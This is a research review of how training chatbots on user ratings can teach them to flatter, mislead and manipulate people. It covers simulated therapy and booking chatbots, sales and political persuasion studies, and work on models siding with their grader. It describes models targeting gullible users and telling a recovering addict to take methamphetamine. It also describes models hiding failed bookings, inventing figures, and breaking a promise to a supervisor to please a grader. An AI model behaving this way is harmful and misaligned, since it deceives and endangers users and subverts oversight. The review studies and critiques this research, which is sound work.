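The calculation simplifies the real training process. KTO trained the model on the best and worst conversations, not on the average rating, and a trained model may not reach the best policy. The calculation shows which behavior the reward favors, but it does not predict how quickly or how much a model's behavior will change.

### Recognizing users without a label

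The researchers worried that telling the chatbot a user was gullible was too close to telling it the user was gameable, so they tried four other versions, this time with half the users gameable.

| Version | What distinguishes gameable users | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite colour | Notes mention red things, not blue ones | Learned faster than with the gullible label |
| Easy openings | No notes, but fairly clear hints in the first message | Also learned faster |
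| Hard openings | No notes and only subtle hints | Struggled with one reply per conversation, did better with two |
| Identical openings | Nothing until the user answers the first reply | Learned easily, but often misjudged the user |

In the colour version, a gameable user might own a lucky red armband, while another user might keep a blue stress ball at work. The colours have nothing to do with gullibility, so the chatbot could only have learned the link from the ratings. It learned to use the colours faster than it learned to exploit users labelled gullible, perhaps because the label made the safety-trained model more careful at first. Anything that correlates with easy approval could serve as a cue, including things no reviewer would think to check, such as writing style or time of day.

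When the openings are identical, the chatbot has to learn about the user from the conversation. Williams and colleagues report that in both this version and the one with hard openings, 75% of conversations with gameable users were harmful, as were 20% of those with other users. The 75% is close to the highest possible score, which the researchers put at around 90%. The maximum is below 100% because the model that judged harm often didn't count encouragement to overeat or overspend without evidence that the user was gullible.

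The 20% is worrying for a different reason, because the chatbot encouraged these users even though they would have rated advice against the harmful act more highly. Such mistakes can still be worth making for the sake of higher ratings overall. When half the users are gameable, 79% of the people such a chatbot encourages are gameable (75 out of every 95), well above the 55% threshold.

If 2% of users were gameable, they would account for 200 out of 10,000 conversations, and the same chatbot would harm 150 of them. It would also harm 1,960 of the other users, so only 7% of the people it encouraged would be gameable, and its average rating would fall. Further training would push it to stop harming users or to become much more selective. The researchers note more generally that the figures would probably depend on the share of gameable users.

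The experiments show that a chatbot can find a tiny minority with a clear label and can sort a mixed population by subtle cues, but not that it can find a tiny minority by subtle cues, which is the case closest to real use. However, a deployed assistant may have months of conversation to draw on, and some combinations of weak cues are strong evidence. Three independent cues that are each four times as likely among gameable users give a combined likelihood ratio of 64, just above the break-even point of 61.

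### What the chatbot writes when asked to reason

None of this training involved written reasoning. Afterwards, the researchers gave a therapy chatbot trained with 10% gameable users a scratchpad, a hidden space where it could plan its reply. They compared its plans for the same person when the notes listed different traits.

One of these users, Pedro, has been off methamphetamine for three days and fears losing his job because he can't stay awake. When his notes listed independent traits, the chatbot planned to warn him about relapsing and look for other ways to cope. When the notes listed gullible traits instead, it wrote that it needed to validate his beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy". It planned not to mention the negative consequences, and then told him to take the drug.

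In the scratchpads, the chatbot almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. The researchers tried to make this impossible by adding to one user's notes that thousands of doctors were certain he would die if he took the drug. The chatbot still recommended it in most replies. In some plans it declared the doctors wrong, and in one it misread the notes and claimed that he would die if he did *not* take the drug. It advised against the drug in only one of 20 attempts, which was the only time in the study that the researchers saw written reasoning change a harmful decision.

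Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, after the human habit of finding arguments for what one already wants to do. In rare cases, the chatbot didn't appeal to the user's welfare. In one plan, its stated motive was to keep control over the user's life. In another test, the chatbot encouraged a woman to buy a handbag that cost more than her monthly rent. When someone posing as an outside observer later pointed out that it gave other people the opposite advice, it admitted tailoring its answer to her traits and defended doing so.

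These plans look like planning about how to influence a person, but they don't prove intent. The chatbot learned its behaviour without writing any plans, so the plans can't have produced it. They may be explanations that the model generates to fit a reply it was already likely to give. The instructions may also have shaped them. When the researchers asked for ordinary reasoning, the plans were vague, so they told the chatbot to keep questioning its own motives until it reached the root of them. A model pressed this hard for a hidden motive may make one up. The researchers say that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, and they draw no firm conclusion about intent.

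The plans are useful for monitoring a chatbot but not fully reliable. A reader of Pedro's scratchpad would notice the problem at once, but in many of the others the chatbot claims to be acting in the user's interest. *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge When Optimizing* says the models "seem to internalize the bad behavior". The scratchpad also changed the behaviour it was supposed to reveal. When the booking chatbot used one, it stopped inventing bookings but still didn't mention the error.

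### How realistic are the simulated users?

The researchers wrote the users' weaknesses into the prompts. In the overspending scenario, for example, they told the rating model that a gameable user would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend. In the booking setting, they told it that the user doesn't like errors. Predictably, praise and false confirmations earned high ratings. The experiments show what training does if some people rate chatbots this way, but they can't show that people do.

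Williams and colleagues accept that the feedback isn't representative of real users, but reply that it doesn't have to be, because the 2% result means a small minority is enough. This is a good answer for therapy talk, since one person in fifty plausibly rewards a chatbot for approving of a bad habit. They did not run the same test in the other three settings, though booking hardly needs it, because anyone can be fooled by an error they cannot see.

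But the reply accounts only for the number of gameable users, and the size of their reaction matters too. The simulated users follow their instructions very consistently. If real gameable users liked approval only a little more than honest advice, so that G was 1 instead of 4.31, then at a base rate of 2% a cue would have to be about 260 times more likely among them than among other users, and few cues are.

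The simulation could also underestimate the reward for manipulation. The other users were very strict, and encouraging them lost the chatbot 5.37 points, which is why indiscriminate flattery scored so poorly. Real people who want to quit smoking may be only mildly annoyed by a chatbot that tells them not to be so hard on themselves. If L were 1 and G were 4, the threshold would fall to 0.2. At 2%, a cue would need a ratio of only about 12, and a chatbot would end up flattering many people who are not gameable. With realistic users, training might produce less precise targeting and more general sycophancy.

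The rating model is another weak point. In most settings it was the same model that the researchers were training, so the chatbot may have learned what Llama rates highly instead of what people would. But flattery and false confirmations can also work on people, which is evidence against this concern. In the risky-advice setting, the researchers found Llama too unrealistic and used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini instead, and the chatbot still learned to manipulate its users.

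The ranking may have made learning easier than it would be in practice, because it always produces a top sixteenth, even when no reply is good. A real user who wants permission to gamble and gets only warnings may never press thumbs up, which would leave the chatbot with no positively rated replies to imitate.

A common objection is that the booking tool fails every time, while a real one might fail once in a hundred attempts. Williams and colleagues answer that they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge in plausible settings, not how often it does. A better answer is that the chatbot can use the error message to identify exactly when a lie will be rewarded. If failures were rare, it would have fewer examples and learn more slowly, but it would still have an incentive to lie about them, and it would lose no reward by being honest about successful bookings.

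The timing of the rating is a more serious limitation. The simulated conversation ends before the couple arrive at the restaurant, whereas many real services would hear from them afterwards. The risky advice setting has a similar flaw, because simulated users who take the risk always enjoy it. The researchers call this unrealistic and suggest that a chatbot could learn to encourage only those likely to have a good experience in the short term. Whether it could depends on how predictable such experiences are, which the researchers didn't test.

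The conversations were also short. The researchers tried training over as many as ten replies, but training was unstable and didn't produce clearly more harm than training over one or two. They expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long conversations improve. The work on recommenders gives some reason to agree, but these experiments provide no evidence for that prediction.

Finally, no real person took part. Repeatedly releasing a chatbot that might encourage addicts to relapse would be hard to justify, and Williams and colleagues cite both ethics and cost as reasons not to test on real users. They point to an experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which training on approval led models to mislead human evaluators in lower-stakes tasks. Since a model usually has no information about the evaluator who will grade it, they consider that result a conservative estimate of what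 would happen with users. This is plausible for a model's ability to target people. The result is weaker evidence of how often users would reward the harm, because an evaluator who misses an error is making a different mistake from a user who wants to hear that one more cigarette is fine.

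## Models trained to win over buyers, voters and evaluators

The experiments with simulated users do not show whether a chatbot that has learned to please a simulated rater would also win over a person. Other teams trained or tuned models on real or simulated human reactions, then measured how human shoppers, evaluators and survey participants responded. None of them used those responses for further training.

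### Competing for a simulated audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to compete for simulated buyers, voters and social media users. The training had three steps:

1. The model reads a source text, which is an Amazon product description, a congressional candidate's biography or a news article. It writes two competing messages about it, with instructions to win people over while staying faithful to the source.
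2. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini plays 20 characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character reads both messages, writes down a reaction and picks one.
3. The message that most characters picked becomes a training example, and the other is discarded.

Under rejection fine-tuning, the model simply learns to imitate the winning messages and the reasoning it wrote before them. This is close to the training in the booking example, except that here every pair has a winner even if both messages are poor. The second method, text feedback, adds an exercise. The model must also predict what each character wrote about the two messages, so training reduces the sum

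loss = −log P(winning message) − Σ log P(reaction of character i)

where P is the probability that the model gives to a text, and Σ adds up the 20 characters. A vote shows only which message won, while a written reaction may show that the buyer liked the promise of a long battery life. A shop could do something similar by training on written reviews as well as star ratings.

The trained models then competed against their original versions on 1,024 new source texts per task. A score of 50% would mean training had made no difference. GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, checked the messages for harmful content. The table shows some of the results, with each model's success next to the harmful content found in its messages.

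| Task, model and method | Wins against original | What GPT-4o looked for | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.41% | +6% |
| Sales, Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14% |
| Elections, Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | Invented figures | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26% |
| Elections, Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | Invented figures | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22% |
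| Social media, Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | Invented figures | 1.66% | 4.79% | +189% |
| Social media, Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | Invented figures | 7.78% | 5.53% | −29% |

In their abstract, El and Zou pair a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. Llama gained the 6.3 points through rejection fine-tuning, which raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%, while the 14.0% rise came with text feedback. The sentence on elections mixes both models and methods. The 4.9-point gain came from Llama with text feedback, but the harms (22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric) came from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning, which gained 2.4 points. Only the social media figures come from a single trained model. Pairing the figures correctly doesn't change the general picture much, since Llama with text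 feedback gained 5.9 points in sales alongside the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing.

A bigger problem is that the relative increases make small changes look large. Llama's 14% rise in misrepresentation is an increase from about 23 pitches in 1,024 to about 27. GPT-4o checked each set three times, and its rates correspond to 18, 26 and 26 misleading pitches before training and 28, 26 and 26 after, so the whole difference comes from one low count before training and one slightly high count after it. The evidence that Qwen invented more figures on social media is much stronger, because the counts rose from 16–18 posts to 48–50, a gap far too wide to be explained by variation between checks.

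The opposite happened with Llama on social media, where posts with invented figures fell from about 80 to 57 while the audience came to like the posts more. Evidently, winning an audience doesn't always require more falsehood. Before training, Llama invented figures nearly five times as often as Qwen, but after text feedback the two models had similar rates. Perhaps the audience favoured a style with a moderate number of invented figures, and training moved both models towards it.

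The checks were also crude. El and Zou count any number that the source doesn't contain as disinformation. This catches a post that raised a bombing's death toll from "at least 78" to 80, but it would also catch a candidate's years in office if the model had worked them out from the dates. It misses lies without numbers. The populism check looked for phrases such as "fight for the people", which many honest candidates use.

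With the film characters as the audience, harm rose in 18 of the 20 combinations of model, method and check. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Training still made the models more persuasive, but harm rose in only 13 of 20 combinations. Misrepresentation and populism rose again, by more than before in six of eight cases. With text feedback, for example, the share of Llama's pitches that were misleading rose from 2.44% to 3.58%. Encouragement of unsafe acts mostly fell.

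### Did the falsehoods win the votes?

The extra falsehoods probably won few of the added votes, which weakens the case for calling this feedback gaming. In sales, text feedback raised Llama's share of misleading pitches by 0.32 percentage points. Even if each extra misleading pitch had turned an even contest into a certain win, together they would have added only 0.16 points to the win rate, which rose by 5.9. The same calculation for Qwen on social media gives at most 1.6 points out of 7.5. GPT-4o, which checked for falsehoods, may have missed some, but most of the improvement probably came from livelier writing or some other feature that it wasn't checking for. Qwen's sales pitches are further evidence, since rejection fine-tuning raised their misrepresentation rate from 0.91% to 1.43% but their win rate by less than a tenth of a point.

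So the extra falsehoods seem to be more a side effect of training than the reason the models won. They could still harm buyers. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. The simulated buyers chose between pitches and never received a product, so nothing in the training could penalize the made-up detail. El and Zou note that real users might recognize fabrications and punish them.

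They did test one trained model, Llama with text feedback in the sales task, on people. Participants saw 49 pairs of product descriptions, one from the trained model and one from the original, and said which would make them more likely to buy. They preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, almost exactly the rate in the simulation. This is good evidence that a model can learn from simulated buyers how to appeal to real ones. It is slightly weaker than the reported significance suggests, because there were only 38 participants and many of them judged the same pairs.

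The participants' responses provide very little evidence that people reward deception. At a rate of 2.6%, only one or two of the 49 trained pitches would have been misleading. The participants also had no part in the training, which used only the simulated votes. El and Zou leave training on real human feedback to future work.

### Evaluators with three minutes to find the error

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's wrong answers harder for people to catch. RLHF usually means training a chatbot to score highly on a reward model. In the study, a small model did two tasks with known correct answers. In one, it read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

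The researchers used three rewards. The first was a reward model trained on annotators' judgements of answers and arguments in an earlier study. The second was a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people type in their own requests and pick the better of two models' replies. These votes are user feedback in the strict sense, though the voters were not asking about these passages. The third, for programming, was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise, because there were too few human judgements to train a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators had checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own, and the automatic reward agreed with their verdicts nearly as well as the evaluators agreed with one another.

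The people who tested the trained models had not supplied any of these rewards. Wen and colleagues gave 35 experienced readers three minutes per question and 10 programming students ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Evaluators' errors, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
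| Annotators' judgements | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares wrong answers to the same questions. The evaluators approved more answers after training, although the models were barely more accurate. The trained question-answering model made up statistics and argued consistently for one answer, whereas the original sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often. This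 suggests that the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning itself, was responsible.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for this experiment. The code cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 482, so the model couldn't have worked out the right answer to 86–88% of the questions. The reward models received none of the passage. Because the model usually couldn't find the answer and the reward models couldn't check it, training could improve little except how convincing the arguments sounded.

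They reran the training with Chatbot Arena votes, giving a newer model and the reward model the full passage, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model and the cut passages, accuracy stayed close to guessing but no longer fell as the reward rose. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the judge's information on purpose, because people often can't check long documents either. That is reasonable to study, but their paper doesn't mention it and presents the set-up as standard practice.

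Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests with people, so the measured rise in approved errors still stands, but it supports a narrower claim than the paper's title. Training on approval produced convincing wrong answers when the model mostly had no honest way to earn approval, much like a booking assistant whose tool has failed. The result doesn't show that this happens when a model could earn the same approval by being right. The programming result has held up better, because its reward depended partly on whether the code worked and nobody has rerun it. However, the set-up truncated about 35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to follow.

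The critics object that this experiment provides little evidence about how often ordinary training on annotators' judgements leads a model to mislead people. They don't dispute that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to do so, and Carroll is also a co-author of the experiments on simulated users.

### Opinion change as the reward

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, came closest to using the reactions of people talking to a chatbot. Across three studies, later published in *Science*, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for an assigned position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers measured persuasion against a control group that did not have one.

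The first study supplied the data for two kinds of training:

- **Imitation.** The researchers trained models to copy 9,270 of the most persuasive conversations.
- **A reward model.** They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a participant's opinion would move, given the conversation so far. In later studies, the chatbot wrote 12 or 20 possible replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

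The researchers therefore optimized for predicted opinion change. The signal came from real people, but the researchers tested the result on new participants, whose reactions weren't used for further training. The signal also didn't measure approval, since nobody pressed thumbs up and participants may have changed their minds without enjoying the conversation.

The reward model made open models 2.3 points more persuasive on average. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's effect on opinions from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for choosing among them to matter. Training models to imitate persuasive conversations had no clear effect.

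That last result is surprising, because imitation resembles the simplest form of training on thumbs up. One possible reason is that how far an opinion shifts depends on the participant as well as the chatbot. The most successful conversations will include many with people who were easy to persuade, and copying what the chatbot said to them may not help with anyone else. The reward model could also learn from less successful conversations, and it had about six times as many examples.

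Prompting did about as well as the reward model. The best of eight prompting strategies, which told the chatbot to concentrate on facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. The reward model produced the same 2.3-point gain on open models and a much smaller one on commercial models. In relative terms, Hackenburg and colleagues put the largest gain from post-training (training done after a model has learned from its initial body of text) at 51% and the gain from prompting at 27%.

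They also checked 466,769 claims made by the models, using a language model with web search whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. About 81% of the claims were accurate.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the reward model to open models | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Training open models to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
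| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Telling Llama-3.1-405B to use made-up information | −0.7 (could be chance) | −2.5 |

Hackenburg and colleagues could not see how OpenAI had trained the two versions of GPT-4o, so they couldn't tell whether user ratings contributed to the large difference between them. The fact-based prompt also reduced accuracy. When the March version followed that prompt, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts.

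The last row of the table suggests that the models did not persuade people by lying to them. Telling a model to fabricate made it less accurate and no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, the number of false claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Models that made more claims persuaded more people, and a model that keeps adding claims presumably runs out of accurate ones. If so, the errors are a by-product, as the false claims in the sales pitches seem to be.

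The number of claims only partly explains what the reward model selected, though. The reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation to the open models. The researchers estimate from the prompts that each extra claim is worth 0.30 points, so the added claims would account for about 0.35 of the 2.3 points. The reward model must also have selected for something else that works, but the published averages don't show what.

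The study also found that giving the models personal information, including age, politics and the participant's reasons for their view, added only 0.4 points on average. Chatbots in simulations learned to pick out gameable users, which might suggest a larger effect, but the two results measure different things. An argument about immigration policy may work similarly on most people, whereas encouragement to relapse gets a good rating from a few users and a bad one from the rest, so knowing which users will respond well helps much more.

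### Learning to side with the grader

All these experiments reward a particular kind of output. A model might also learn something more general: to work out what its grader rewards and produce it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using four successive versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during one training run. That run trained for capabilities and included no safety training, so these are not versions that OpenAI released.

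This tendency is hard to detect because a model that serves users and a model that serves its grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users want. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed. They trained one copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers, which described a grader that prefers one style of code and users who prefer another. A second copy learned the reverse. For each style, they calculated

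gap = how often the first copy uses the style its grader prefers − how often the second copy uses that same style

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preferences over the users'. The main results use odds instead of raw rates so that styles a model already used nearly always or nearly never would still count. Changing only the model's beliefs about the grader wouldn't have been enough, since a model that wanted to help users might reasonably assume that users share the grader's taste.

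Over 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader grew from the earliest version to the latest, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. When the documents set users against the leadership, the balance changed comparatively little. The trend was clear on some tasks and mixed on others.

In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the job. The documents in this test described a conflict between the grader and OpenAI's leadership, rather than between the grader and users. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it believed that the grader rewarded finished tasks and the leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time if it believed the opposite. The early version's figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

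In these documents the grader is a program that scores code, and no person rated anything in the experiment, so the link to user feedback is an inference. When a chatbot is trained on thumbs-up ratings, the user is the grader, and siding with the grader means giving the reply the user will approve of now, even if another would serve them better. A model with that general aim wouldn't need to discover flattery and false confirmations separately through trial and error, because it could work out from the conversation what a new kind of user would reward. Højmark and colleagues caution that a model may behave this way in coding tasks and not in chat, so whether training on user ratings produces this behavior remains untested.

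The evidence is also limited to one training run. The researchers had checked their method on models deliberately trained to please a grader, OpenAI's leadership or users, and it worked least well for the model trained to please users. That model still appeared to lean slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers give several plausible explanations, including that this model had learned its role less thoroughly than the others. A constant bias would not make the gap grow over training, so that growth is more reliable than the method's estimate of how much weight a model gives to users.

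### Which parts of the loop have been run

In the full loop, people's reactions determine the reward, training on that reward changes the policy, and people's reactions to the changed policy start the next round. The table shows how much of this loop each experiment covered.

| Experiment | Where the signal came from | What it changed | People who met the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users | The policy, over repeated rounds | None |
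| El and Zou | 20 simulated characters | The policy | 38 participants comparing sales pitches |
| Wen and colleagues, questions | Annotators and Chatbot Arena users, from earlier projects | The policy | 35 evaluators |
| Wen and colleagues, programs | Two automatic tests | The policy | 10 students |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, reward model | Opinion changes of earlier participants | The choice among replies | New participants |
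| Hackenburg and colleagues, imitation | Opinion changes of earlier participants | The policy | New participants, with no clear gain in persuasion |

Researchers have tested every step of the cycle at least once, but not all of them together. The only experiment that repeated the cycle had no human participants. The experiments with people used only one round of feedback, and it is hard to predict what further rounds would have done. A small bias can compound, as the false confirmations did in the booking example, but people could also correct it. Buyers who were promised a silicone case and received something else might trust the next pitch less, and feedback collected at that point would count against the lie.

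The people tested also had different motives from most users. Wen and colleagues paid evaluators to find mistakes, which makes it more impressive that the models fooled them but also means that these evaluators had no wish to hear a particular answer. The shoppers weren't spending their own money, and the participants in the political studies hadn't sought out a debate. Nobody in these tests brought their own problem, hoped for a certain reply and then rated the one they got. The laboratory evidence that models learn to exploit such hopes still comes from simulated users.

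A team could study repeated retraining on real user feedback without putting anyone at serious risk. Volunteers could ask a chatbot their own factual questions and rate the answers. The team would retrain the chatbot on those ratings every week for a few months and compare it with a copy retrained on whether its answers had been checked as correct. If volunteers rated the first chatbot's wrong answers higher and higher, but not the second's, training on the ratings would probably be the cause. A third group, who rated each answer only after seeing the correct one, would show how much of the problem comes from collecting ratings before people know the correct answer.

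## Whether real users reward answers that mislead or flatter them

Training on user feedback can teach a chatbot to flatter or mislead people only if some of them reward it for doing so. The simulated users did this because their prompts told them to, but real users also do it to some extent. People rate a chatbot that takes their side higher than one that tells them they are wrong. They also give more thumbs up than average to conversations in which the chatbot Claude may have distorted their beliefs or choices. But when researchers made chatbots even more agreeable, average ratings did not rise.

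### Thumbs up for Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 563,612 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave 79.8% of them a thumbs up. The researchers wanted to know whether this share differed when a conversation could have distorted what the user believed, valued or did.

A small Claude model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then graded each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Over 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's, though that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. The table covers conversations graded moderate or severe. The share in ordinary use comes from a separate random sample of 1.5 million conversations, because conversations that users rate are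 not typical.

| What the conversation could distort | Example | Share of ordinary use | Thumbs up, against the 79.8% average | Thumbs up where the user showed signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a user's theory about a government plot | 0.5% | Higher | Higher |
| Value judgements | The user relies on Claude to say whether they are a good person | 0.5% | Higher | Lower |
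| Actions | The user regularly hands significant decisions to Claude | 0.9% | Higher | Lower |

The first row is closest to sycophancy. In these conversations, Claude most often validated what the user already suspected and rarely invented false information. In severe cases, it answered claims of surveillance with "CONFIRMED". The users had usually asked for this validation, so many of them were getting what they wanted.

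The last column covers conversations in which users appeared to adopt a false belief or act against their own values. Some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me". Conversations in which users acted against their values got fewer thumbs up, which is unsurprising because the researchers often identified them by the user's regret. More worryingly, people who had adopted a false belief, and in some cases ended relationships over it, still rated the conversation well, presumably because they hadn't found out that it was false.

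These comparisons don't show that validation caused the higher ratings. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more balanced reply, and each rating applied to a whole conversation. The topic of conversation probably doesn't explain the higher ratings, because the researchers found the same pattern across topics.

Timing could explain a small part of the gap in ratings. The share of thumbs up rose from about 73% in December 2024 to 84% in October 2025, and potentially distorting conversations also became more common, particularly after May 2025. If they were twice as common from June onwards as before, and users rated them like any other conversation from the same month, they would average 80.7% thumbs up. That is almost a percentage point above the overall figure, because more of them would come from the months with high ratings. A much larger gap would need another explanation.

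### Does a reward model pick up the same preference?

Training a reward model on more than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may weaken the incentive to mislead or flatter users. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw a reply that would distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. For each conversation, they sampled 32 replies and used the reward model to choose the best from increasingly large subsets of them.

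The share of distorting replies changed little when the reward model had more replies to choose from. The model didn't favor distorting replies, as people who pressed thumbs up seemed to, but it didn't select against them either, even when better replies were available.

Some of the replies counted as distorting users' actions are good service, and a thumbs up for those is no cause for concern. In one test conversation, a user with a report due at five, who had not eaten by one o'clock, asked the chatbot to "just decide for me". The reward model gave 0.84 to a reply that ordered the user to eat immediately and −0.14 to one that gave similar advice but left the choice to the user. Many people would also prefer the first reply.

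### Who presses the button

Users rate few of their conversations with chatbots. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of a chat assistant for software developers over nine weeks. They rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 replies, or 0.6%, and about 2% of conversations. But many people rate occasionally. In *Constraining Participation* (2024), a survey of 526 chatbot users, 400 had used the thumbs buttons at some point, but only 152 had also written a comment.

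Neither the users who give ratings nor the conversations they rate are a random sample. Anthropic expects very good and very bad conversations to be overrepresented. On Claude, giving a thumbs up or thumbs down sends Anthropic the full conversation, which may discourage people from rating private ones.

This selection could create an apparent preference for flattery that most users don't have. Suppose that 60% of users are satisfied with an ordinary reply and 60% with a flattering one. After an ordinary reply, 1% of users press a button whether they are satisfied or not, so 60% of the ratings are positive. After a flattering reply, satisfied users are in a generous mood and 2% of them press it, against 1% of the dissatisfied. The share of positive ratings is then

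(0.60 × 2%) ÷ (0.60 × 2% + 0.40 × 1%) = 75%

The flattering reply looks 15 points better although it satisfied no more people.

People who stop using a product also stop rating it. *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants* (2023) gives an example in which 60% of users are satisfied but dissatisfied users are 30 percentage points less likely to return, so a survey of current users would show 68% satisfaction. If people who dislike flattery leave a flattering chatbot, its ratings will increasingly come from people who like it.

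Selection is a good reason to doubt that the thumbs data describe Claude's users in general. But it is still a problem for a developer who trains on thumbs, as OpenAI did before its GPT-4o update of April 2025, because training uses only the ratings that people give. In the example, training would favour flattery as strongly as if the 15-point difference were real.

### Experiments on taking the user's side

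Experiments avoid this problem by asking everyone for a rating and assigning replies at random. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three such experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behaviour. One also varied how warm and human the reply sounded, and the other whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. In the third, participants had an eight-turn conversation with a chatbot about a real conflict from their own lives.

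The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after the sycophantic reply, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source varied (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
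| Willingness to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

People gave better ratings to replies that left them less willing to apologize or make amends. When Cheng and colleagues analysed messages that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. Neither a warmer tone nor being told that an AI had written the reply changed how far people thought they were in the right. Participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair, so many of them probably thought they were rewarding an honest opinion.

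The main weakness of the experiments is that they compared approval only with disapproval, so the difference in ratings could come from liking flattery or from disliking criticism. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral reply because they found that people often read neutrality as approval.

### More flattery does not always earn more

Three other studies from 2026 help separate the two explanations. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral chatbot. In the study, 500 people discussed a personal situation with sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions, without labels, and chose which one to continue with. The sycophantic version was the choice of 54.6%, compared with the 33% expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the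 others to say it gave the most useful advice. The neutral version may have seemed unusually cold, because a second model had removed any validating language from its replies.

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment in which 1,364 people either had no chatbot or were assigned one of the three versions for 12 conversations. Those with the sycophantic version found the conversations more helpful throughout and felt increasingly understood. They showed no sign of liking the flattery less once they had time to think, though three weeks may be too short for that to happen. They were also slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people than those with the neutral version (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), a difference that a rating of the chatbot would not measure.

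The other two studies compared sycophantic chatbots with a model's normal behaviour. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version had instructions to put accuracy above agreement, two had instructions to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and the normal version had no such instructions. The accuracy-first version scored 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, against 4.41 for the normal one, and people found it less respectful and trustworthy. The sycophantic versions did no better than the normal one.

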